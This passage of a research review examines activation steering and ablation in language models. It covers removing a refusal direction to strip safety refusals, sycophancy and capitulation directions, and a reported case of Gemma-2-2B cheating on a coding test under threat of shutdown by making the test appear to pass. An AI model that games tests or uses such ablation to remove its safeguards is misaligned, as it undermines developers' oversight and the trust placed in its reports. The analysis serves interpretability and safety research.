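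The direction may also reflect the wording of the questions. GPT-4o was instructed to add 0.5 to the reasoning score if a question contained numbers and 0.3 for each calculation, so the contrast is partly between questions with and without numbers. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) repeated the comparison in Qwen3-0.6B with 400 questions matched for length. One direction separated reasoning from factual questions with 99.75% accuracy, but a classifier based only on which words each question used reached 96%. Nabi also compared the model with a version that had undergone reinforcement learning on mathematics. The two versions' directions had an average cosine of only 0.45, although each still separated the questions. An edit computed before such training would probably need to be recomputed afterwards.

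Hong and colleagues found that activations for two sets of programming problems lay near the boundary between the two groups, and they attribute this to coding's need for both memory and reasoning. The position of these activations doesn't show whether the model depends on the direction to write code.

### Why lowering a score is easier than raising it

In *Painless Activation Steering*, Cui and Chen (2025) tested steering on a wider range of tasks, 18 in total, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their method runs the model on a labelled dataset and computes a vector from the questions the model got right and wrong, so it needs no handwritten contrast pairs. One of the three versions they tested uses only the questions the model got wrong, and contrasts the correct option with the one the model chose.

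The best version for each group of tasks raised accuracy by an average of 10.1 points on social bias, 5.2 on moral judgment and 34.8 on sycophancy and truthfulness. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning (two sets of science questions and one of problems from the LSAT, a law school entrance exam), the average changes in Llama-3.1-8B and Nous-Hermes-2 ranged from −1 to +3 points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B gained 2.6 to 7.2 points, but it started with much lower scores, so steering may have corrected a problem with how it answered multiple-choice questions.

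Steering's failure to improve reasoning is little evidence that it can't suppress it. Cui and Chen suggest that the failure may come from adding the same vector to every activation. If two questions with different answers produce identical activations at the edited layer, the added vector can't supply the missing calculation that would distinguish them, so the activations stay identical and the model will get at least one question wrong.

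The same addition can easily disrupt a working calculation. Suppose a later unit outputs $\max(0, u)$, where $u$ is 2 for one question and 1 for the other. If steering lowers both values by 3, the unit outputs 0 both times, and any later step that relied on it gets the same value for both questions. Steering can improve an answer in the reverse case. If $u$ is −1 and −2, the unit outputs 0 for both questions, but adding 3 changes the outputs to 2 and 1, so later steps can use a difference that was already there. This fits the experiments of Sinii and colleagues, where trained offsets seemed to strengthen skills the model already had.

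Cui and Chen's results show that an activation edit can easily lower a knowledge score without being selective. As a side effect, their sycophancy vectors cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU by 17 to 38 points. Steering strengths of up to 32 caused much of this kind of damage. With strengths limited to 5, the loss from the sycophancy and truthfulness vectors averaged 9% across the three models.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a set of sparse autoencoder features linked to arithmetic reasoning in a model trained by reinforcement learning. Switching them off lowered accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on a harder mathematics test. Setting the same features to a target level raised accuracy by only about 6 points, while the reinforcement learning itself raised it by about 34.

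The suppression was also fairly selective. Switching off the same number of random features had almost no effect, and switching off features linked to answer format changed accuracy by less than one point. Scores for logical deduction and science questions stayed essentially the same, even though the arithmetic features were active during logical deduction. These stable scores are good evidence of selectivity only if the model was well above chance on those tests before the intervention. The model kept about two thirds of its GSM8K score, so it must have had other ways to solve many of the problems.

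*ChainSearch* (2026) introduces an arithmetic task in which a model can backtrack while searching for a solution. A linear classifier could predict from the activations whether the reasoning was correct, but steering along the classifier's directions did not consistently improve performance. This result doesn't show whether ablating those directions would harm performance.

### Correcting a bias in logical arguments

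Steering can raise a model's reasoning score when a bias lowers it. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion sounds true. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. For example, "All apples are edible fruits; all apples are fruits; therefore all edible fruits are fruits" is invalid, although every statement in it is true.

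The vector was the model's average activation when it judged an argument correctly minus its average activation when it judged one incorrectly. The table shows the results at the best strength between −3 and 3. The bias score averages two differences in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments and one between valid and invalid arguments of equal plausibility.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias score |
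|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% → 73.6% | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% → 85.1% | 30.8 → 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% → 83.3% | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9% → 89.9% | 5.4 → 1.0 |

The model can make these gains without reasoning better. The researchers found that negative strengths generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and positive strengths improved it on invalid ones, so the vector largely controls how readily the model answers "valid". Suppose the logit for "valid" minus the logit for "invalid" is 3 for valid arguments and 1 for invalid ones. The model then calls everything valid and scores 50%. Subtracting 2 from both differences gives 1 and −1, and the model scores 100%, although it distinguishes valid from invalid arguments no better than before. Correcting such a preference also automatically lowers the bias score, because the score includes the difference in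 accuracy between valid and invalid arguments.

No fixed steering strength helped Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen 2.5 3B, so Valentino and colleagues tried a conditional edit. For each new argument, the edit finds the most similar activations among labelled training examples, takes a majority vote on whether the argument is valid, and steers towards that answer. Llama's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6%, while Qwen's did not change. Llama's activations must have contained information about validity that did not fully affect its answers. But the labelled examples also contributed to the gain, so it does not come purely from the model's own reasoning. Reversing the edit would probably make Llama wrong most of the time while leaving that information in place, as with a false-belief edit that makes a model name the wrong location.

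The ordinary edit sometimes harmed other kinds of deduction. On ProntoQA, where a model must combine several premises to decide whether a statement is true or false, Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 62.2% to 52.2%. Guessing scores about 50%, so Gemma lost about four fifths of its margin above chance. Its syllogism score fell by less than 2 points. The same kind of edit raised the ProntoQA scores of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B by 4.0 and 2.8 points. Perplexity on English text rose by 8.6% in Gemma and by no more than 4% in the other two models.

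### The same method in different models

Such differences between models are common. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Two of the methods compress worked examples into a vector that should let the model do the task without seeing them. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and a task vector is a copy of the whole residual stream from one layer. The 11 tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation.

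The table shows the share of model-task pairs in which the vector recovered at least half, or at least 90%, of the model's accuracy with five examples.

| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% |

Translation into English usually needed few heads, while translation from English needed more and often worked poorly. For capital cities in one Mistral model, function vectors had no effect until they included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and they continued to improve up to 512. The researchers found no architectural feature of the models that explained the differences.

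The third method, DoLa, compares the predictions of the last layer with those of an earlier one to favour factual answers, and doesn't use a steering vector. It improved scores on a truthfulness test for the original Llama 7B and Pythia 6.9B, but made little difference or slightly lowered scores for most of the other models.

Attempts to disable a skill, rather than produce one, have also had inconsistent results. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes replacing the outputs of attention heads with their averages. In Qwen3, doing this to heads with an identified role in logic lowered accuracy far more than doing it to other heads. In Llama 3.1, editing just eight heads of any identified role had nearly the full effect, so the roles were hard to separate. Mistral got much worse whichever heads the researchers edited.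 An edit that is selective in a model where a skill depends on a few heads may be destructive in one where the skill is spread over half of them.

### What happened to neighbouring abilities

Two further experiments compared reasoning with factual recall. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) disabled the layers, heads and neurons that were most active in one kind of task. It reports that disabling the reasoning components lowered performance by 14% on linguistic puzzles and 3% on recall, while disabling the recall components did nearly the reverse. Disabling random components lowered performance by 2% on each. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) describes a cruder edit, removing one whole layer at a time.

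The next table puts these results beside the main edits to coding and arithmetic. Each loss is a share of the original score.

| Edit | Ability lowered | Loss | Other ability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering at layer 15, Llama 2 7B | Predicting code | 40% | Predicting text | 20% |
| Zeroing weights, Llama-3.1-8B | Writing Python | 100% | School mathematics | 78% |
| Zeroing weights, Llama-3.2-3B | Writing Python | 100% | School mathematics | 19% |
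| Switching off arithmetic features | School mathematics | 32% | Logical deduction | About 0% |
| Disabling reasoning components | Linguistic puzzles | 14% | Factual recall | 3% |
| Removing a critical layer | Mathematics | 60–80% | Factual recall | 10–30% |

Only the changes to weights eliminated a skill's score, and in Llama-3.1-8B they also removed most of the mathematics score. The edits to activations left most of the target score intact. Removing coding harmed mathematics, much as switching off units chosen for theory of mind harmed entity tracking, so social reasoning does not look like a special case.

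Factual recall is a poor protected test for reasoning because it usually takes fewer steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and an edit lowers this to 85% for every kind of task. Accuracy falls by about a tenth on one-step questions but by two thirds on ten-step problems, from $0.95^{10}\approx 60\%$ to $0.85^{10}\approx 20\%$. Uniform damage could therefore produce the pattern in the last row of the table even if no layer is specific to mathematics. A fair protected test for false-belief reasoning would take about as many steps as the false-belief questions, for example by asking the model to follow an object through the same number of moves.

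## Suppressing refusal, sycophancy and claims to have a mind

Edits aimed at coding, logic or social reasoning have either left much of the skill in place or damaged other skills too. Refusal is the main case where an activation edit has done nearly what researchers wanted. Similar edits work less well on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Removing refusal also changes what models say about minds, a side effect that standard benchmarks miss.

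### One direction for refusing harmful requests

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average activations for harmless instructions from those for harmful ones in 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unedited models refused almost all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction of this difference from the activations at every layer and token nearly eliminated these refusals, and adding the difference vector at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because the poses could be dangerous.

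The edit had little effect on general benchmarks. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
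| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

TruthfulQA was the only benchmark on which every model's score fell. Its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, so it is the benchmark closest to refusal. The other three were very unlikely to detect damage to behaviour related to refusal.

Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and say that the direction's meaning is unclear. It could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. The edit was also much less effective when Llama 2 was given its default system prompt, a message containing safety guidelines that is placed before the conversation. The edited 7B model complied with 79.9% of another set of harmful requests without this prompt and 22.6% with it. In the Qwen models, whose default prompt is minimal, the prompt made little difference. Further tests suggested that the content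 of the prompt does not fully explain the gap. Llama 2 may have a second way of refusing that the edit leaves intact.

### Refusing because the prompt says so

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions it takes to control refusal. They edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct along one, two, three or five directions at once. If a behaviour needs three directions, adding or ablating them should work better with each direction up to the third, and further directions should make little difference. They counted an edit as successful only if the response changed as intended and still made sense.

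One direction was enough to suppress refusal of harmful requests in both models. Different methods of computing it gave distinct directions that worked about equally well, so there is no unique refusal direction. Similarly, Luo and colleagues found that vectors only loosely aligned with the original sycophancy vector had most of its effect.

However, even ablating five directions did not reliably stop refusals when a prompt told the model to refuse everything and then asked something harmless, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Llama kept refusing, and Qwen's responses often stopped making sense. Ablating the directions for harmful requests also did little to stop these instructed refusals.

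The choice of contrast may explain part of this failure. For instructed refusals, Wang and colleagues recorded activations at the end of finished refusals and answers. The difference between them may encode what the text has already said rather than the decision to refuse, which the model makes before it starts writing. The researchers also ablated the directions only in the middle third of the layers, so later layers could have restored them. The experiment shows that these directions do not control instructed refusal, but comparing activations at the end of the prompt might reveal others that do.

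*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) divides refusals into 11 categories and finds a distinct direction for each. The directions for refusals on safety grounds are similar to each other, while those for unclear requests or tasks beyond the model's abilities are further away. Steering along any of the directions led to much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing too much. After ablation, however, several components of refusal remained. An analysis with sparse autoencoders suggests that the categories share a core of features and that each also has its own features, which affect the style of the refusal. This could explain why adding a vector looks simpler than removing one, since an added vector can affect the output through a single route, while suppression has to block every route.

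### The circuits around a direction

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, compared refusal with sycophancy inside one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They measured refusal in log-odds,

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P},$$

where $P$ is the probability that the response begins with a token typical of refusals. Over 64 harmful prompts, the average was 4.943, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3%. Removing the refusal direction at layer 15 lowered it to −4.064, or 1.7%. Removing it at every layer lowered it to −12.642, which makes such an opening almost impossible.

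Written responses changed less than one would expect from that last figure. Ablation reduced the share of refusals from 93.8% to 6.3% in one test, but only from 98.4% to 31.3% in another. A response can begin without a typical refusal phrase and still decline the request, so the first token is an incomplete measure of refusal.

The researchers then looked for the model's own route to the refusal direction. They treated the model as a network of connections, each carrying the output of one component to a later one. Of the 260,956 connections before layer 15, just 699 were enough to restore 98.8% of the signal along the direction after ablation had removed it. Disabling a larger set of 3,000 connections lowered the log-odds from 4.943 to −9.734, while disabling random sets of the same size left them at about 4.6. With the 3,000 connections still disabled, the researchers put back only the component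 along the refusal direction, a single number per token. The log-odds returned to 4.099, a recovery of

$$\frac{4.099-(-9.734)}{4.943-(-9.734)} = 94.2\%.$$

Sycophancy was more spread out. The researchers gave the model the same question twice, once with an instruction to be sycophantic and once with an instruction not to be, and measured how much the instruction changed its preference for a sycophantic answer. They then replaced parts of the layer-20 activations in the first run with the corresponding parts from the second.

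| Part replaced | Share of the change in preference removed |
|---|---|
| Component along the sycophancy direction | 29.7% |
| Everything except that component | 48.5% |
| The whole activation | 80.8% |

The direction accounts for some, but less than half, of the difference between the two runs. The 29.7% for sycophancy is not directly comparable with the 94.2% for refusal. The researchers chose the 3,000 connections for their effect on the refusal direction, so disabling them mainly damages what the restoration puts back. For sycophancy, they changed the instruction instead, which can affect the activations in many ways.

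Steering still reduced sycophancy substantially. Editing the prompt tokens along one direction closed 54.5% of the gap between the model's sycophantic and ordinary behaviour. Editing the response along another closed 21.0%, and doing both closed 74.9%. Almost all of the second edit's effect passed through just 2,998 connections after layer 20. In a smaller test, ordinary steering lowered the sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7, and steering through only those connections lowered it to 39.4. An edit can thus control a disposition through a small part of the model, even if more of the model is normally involved in producing the behaviour.

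### Giving in when a user objects

One easily scored form of sycophancy occurs when a model answers a factual question correctly, the user objects, and the model switches to a wrong answer. Aamir and Bin Adil call this capitulation and looked for a direction behind it in two studies. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), they found none that they considered usable. In a follow-up two months later, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), they found one in each of the three largest models they tested.

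Both studies used four kinds of objection: plain doubt, a claim to expertise, an emotional appeal and a report that other people disagree. The researchers computed the direction from questions on which a model gave in to some objections and resisted others. For each question, they took the average activations before responses that gave in and subtracted the average before responses that resisted. They then averaged these differences across questions.

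They tested the direction by leaving out one question at a time, recomputing the direction from the rest and scoring the responses to the omitted question. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen response that gave in scores higher than a randomly chosen one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance. They decided in advance that a usable direction had to reach 0.70 and beat directions computed from shuffled labels.

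| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B | Eight Qwen and Llama models, 0.5B to 14B |
| Pool of questions | 300 | 568 |
| Wordings of each kind of objection | 1 | 5 |
| AUROC below 7B | 0.582 and 0.548 | 0.569 to 0.678 |
| AUROC from 7B upwards | Not tested | 0.778 (Qwen 7B), 0.720 (Qwen 14B), 0.710 (Llama 8B) |
| Ablation | None, because no direction passed | Qwen 1.5B, Qwen 7B and Llama 8B |

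Both studies tested small models, and neither found a usable direction in them. A simpler test, which scores the direction on the same responses used to calculate it, would have suggested otherwise. In a pilot with 52 responses, the direction scored 0.81 on that test but only 0.53 on questions left out of the calculation. With 1,536 coordinates and so few examples, a difference in means can separate almost any two groups. The same procedure can find a direction when a strong one exists, since it identified whether a prompt contained an objection with an AUROC of 1.000 in every model.

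The evidence that larger models have a usable direction is uneven. Llama 8B passed by only 0.01, and the researchers chose the best layer for each model without correcting for the number of layers they tried. Ablation, a more direct test, had a clear effect in only one model.

| Model | AUROC | Correct answers reversed before ablation | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
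| Qwen 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

In Qwen 7B, ablation prevented about a quarter of the reversals. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that ablation works when a direction predicts capitulation well enough. Three models are weak evidence for this rule, and the intervals for the two Qwen models overlap so much that the edit may have worked equally well in both. The edit failed more clearly in Llama 8B, where the interval excludes a reduction as large as Qwen 7B's.

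Some choices of measurement mattered more than this 4.8-point effect:

- Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed the verdict on about one response in ten.
- A model can drop its answer without committing to a new one. In Qwen 1.5B, plain doubt caused more reversals than emotional appeals, but counting dropped answers as well reversed the comparison.
- Llama 1B had seemed far more vulnerable to emotional appeals than to plain doubt in the first study. With five wordings of each, the difference disappeared.
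- Some rewordings produced irrelevant replies. When a user said that the model's friends disagreed, models tended to reply that they had no friends.
- The software for editing activations made Llama 8B repeat itself in 13% of responses, with or without the ablation.

The ablation tests also don't show whether the edit was selective, because their results cover only questions that the model first answered correctly. As in Luo and colleagues' tests with mistaken users, a model that had only become more stubborn could appear to have better judgment. Users' objections are sometimes right, and in unedited Qwen 7B they turned 19.4% of wrong answers into correct ones, as well as 18.3% of correct answers into wrong ones. A protected test should check whether the edited model still corrects its mistakes when a user points them out.

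### Cheating on a coding task

The forum post *Emotion steering moves cheat* reports that adding vectors changed how often Gemma-2-2B cheated, but subtracting the direction of a probe for cheating did not. This is weak evidence because the results come from one small model and LessWrong's automatic filter rejected the post under a rule against text written with language models.

In the main scenario, the model had failed a coding test seven times and faced shutdown if it failed again. It could cheat by changing a setting so that the test appeared to pass. Without steering, it did so in 26% of responses. Steering towards "calm and confident" raised this to 44%, and steering the other way lowered it to 4%. The same vectors had a different effect in a scenario where the model could copy a stored solution. There, the unsteered model cheated 46% of the time, and steering in either direction reduced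 cheating, to 8% and 0%.

The author then trained probes on the model's responses and subtracted the probes' directions from its activations while it wrote new responses. One probe was for cheating, and two AI judges scored the effect of subtracting its direction in three conditions. By one judge's scores, cheating did not change on average, while by the other's it fell by 9 points, almost entirely because of a 30-point fall in one condition. With 30 to 50 responses per condition, even a real change of 20 points would be hard to detect. The judges also disagreed about how much the model cheated in the main scenario before the subtraction, with one reporting 80% and the other 33%.

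The post attributes this to the difference between adding and subtracting a vector, but another of its results contradicts that. Subtracting a third vector, computed from stories about AI agents acting with or without permission, lowered cheating by 5 to 45 percentage points in most conditions, and in one case from 65% to 20%. A better explanation is that the vector that worked was a difference in means, while the one that failed came from a classifier. Sadeghi and Becker found that directions suited to reading a property are often poor for steering. The edits also used different layers, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

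Switching off a single sparse autoencoder feature raised cheating by about 25 points, and so did strengthening it. Both edits may have disrupted the model's deliberation, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the feature controls cheating.

### Removing refusal and testing theory of mind

*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing a disposition with social reasoning in the same edited models. The researchers tested whether safety training, which discourages models from claiming to be conscious, also affects theory of mind. They ablated the refusal direction in Llama-3-8B and in the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 to approximate how the models would behave without safety training.

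The edited models were more willing to attribute minds to themselves. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their own agency 2.87 points higher and their own consciousness 2.10 points higher. Their ratings of chatbots' minds rose by 2.28 points, and their ratings of people's minds rose by 0.74, an increase of borderline statistical significance. These changes were a side effect of the edit. The researchers had computed the direction from 260 harmful instructions, only six of which treated the model as even slightly human.

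None of the changes in accuracy on three tests of theory of mind was statistically significant. The table shows these changes in percentage points, averaged over the three models, with intervals calculated from the researchers' reported standard errors.

| Test | Questions | With written reasoning (95% interval) | Without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA (what characters think about each other's thoughts) | 70 | +2.4 (−5.0 to +9.7) | −3.3 |
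| HI-ToM (nested beliefs about where objects are) | 200 | −4.2 (−9.1 to +0.8) | +2.0 |
| SimpleToM (predicting what an uninformed person will do) | 400 | +0.8 (−2.4 to +3.9) | +0.3 |

A non-significant result does not prove that the edit had no effect. The interval for HI-ToM includes a loss of nine points, and estimates for single models ranged from −8.6 to +10.0 points. To show that the edit preserved theory of mind, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a loss matters and then rule out a loss that large. With a limit of three points, only SimpleToM would pass. Somewhat reassuringly, the estimates for the first two tests change sign when the models answer without written reasoning, as one would expect from noise.

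Kim and colleagues showed, at most, that researchers can change a model's disposition to talk about minds without greatly impairing its reasoning about them. They did not try to remove theory of mind, so their experiment does not test whether it could be removed while leaving other abilities intact.

The researchers also compared directions in Llama-3-8B before and after instruction training. The theory-of-mind direction stayed at about 86 degrees to the safety direction, which they take as a sign that the two are independent. But they computed the theory-of-mind direction by contrasting correct with incorrect answers, so it may partly represent correctness. Raj also found that the overlap between two vectors is a poor predictor of how much steering along one affects the other.

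Their follow-up, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), again found no significant change on MoToMQA (−1.4 points) or HI-ToM (+0.2 points). It mentions, without giving figures, that the first models the team tried got worse at theory of mind when claims of consciousness were suppressed, and that this changed with newer releases. Whether suppressing these claims harms theory of mind may therefore depend on how developers trained a particular model.

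### A change in beliefs or a tendency to agree

The edit might make a model agree with whatever a question suggests, rather than specifically change what it says about minds. Refusing and denying are both ways of saying no, so removing refusal could easily have this effect. The follow-up study makes this easier to check because it reports the average ratings themselves. In an added condition, the researchers also steered the models with a "consciousness vector", the difference between activations for responses that affirm being conscious and responses that deny it.

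| What the models rated | Unedited | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness vector added | Human respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology, such as cars and televisions | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Natural things, such as the ocean | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| People | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | |

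The ratings of people barely changed, which could mean either that the edits affect only beliefs about non-human minds or that they create a general tendency to agree. With the consciousness vector added, every average lies between 6.8 and 7.6, so the models rate the minds of cars and televisions almost as highly as those of people. The vector may simply have pushed answers towards 7, where the rating for people already was. Removing the refusal direction seems to cause a weaker version of the same shift, since moving each non-human rating between a third and a half of the way towards 7.5 would give roughly the figures in the table.

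A control experiment addresses part of this objection. In Llama-3-8B, instruction training had turned the direction for attributing minds away from the safety direction, lowering their average cosine by 0.17. The researchers repeated the measurement with questions about physical properties of the same things, such as whether a robot is durable rather than whether it is conscious, and found no significant change. If training had only discouraged saying yes, or talking about robots, the direction for physical properties should have moved too.

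However, the control concerns the geometry of one model, not the edited models' answers. A more direct test would be to ask those models how durable a robot is, and also to reverse the wording, for example by asking to what extent a robot lacks consciousness. Editing should lower a model's rating on the reversed question if it changed the model's view, and raise it if it made the model more agreeable.

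### Why one switch might be enough for a disposition

These experiments suggest a reason why dispositions should be easier to suppress than capabilities. A disposition selects among answers that the model can already produce, while a capability is the computation that produces them. A model that refuses a request can often also answer it, and one number is enough to represent the choice. Suppose that $u_{\text{refuse}}$ and $u_{\text{answer}}$ are the model's preferences for the two responses before it takes harm into account, and $s$ is a signal that the request is harmful. The model refuses if

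$$u_{\text{refuse}} - u_{\text{answer}} + k\,s > 0,$$

where $k$ is the weight that the model gives to the signal. Ablating the direction that carries $s$ removes the last term. The other two are unchanged, and so is the model's ability to write either response.

In the story about Tom's keys, by contrast, the edit has to stop what Tom saw from affecting the model's preference for "bowl" over "drawer". Subtracting a constant doesn't remove that effect, so the edit would have to disrupt the inference, and the model may have more than one way to make it.

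Refusal of harmful requests fits this argument well, but instructed refusal does not. The model can both answer and refuse in that case too, yet ablating five directions failed to stop the refusals. Following an instruction may itself be a capability, which would explain this result, but the argument no longer predicts anything if every disposition that resists editing counts as a capability.

Sycophancy is another counterexample. Giving in to a user is a choice between two answers, but ablating one direction prevented only about a quarter of the reversals in one model and had no clear effect in two others. The choice may depend on varied influences, such as how sure the model is of its first answer, who is objecting and in what tone. If these affect the output separately, there is no single signal $s$ for an edit to remove. The same vectors also had different effects on cheating in different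 scenarios. Raj's results for seven dispositions, under limits on capability loss, were similarly uneven. A more cautious version of the argument is that one direction is enough when the influences on a choice combine into one signal before affecting the output. Safety training may create such a signal for harmful requests by teaching the same response to many different prompts.

After Steele and colleagues removed the belief router from OLMo-2-7B, the model failed every question about a character's belief. The edit probably stopped the model from using the information without erasing it, as we would expect from the argument, even though the result looks like an exception on the capability side.

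Some of the difference between dispositions and capabilities comes from how researchers define success. After Wang and colleagues ablated the direction for refusing harmful requests, the models still refused when a prompt told them to. The edit had removed the tendency to refuse but not the ability, which is enough to suppress a disposition. But if an edited model failed false-belief questions until a prompt told it to think about what each character knew, researchers would say the edit had failed to remove the capability.
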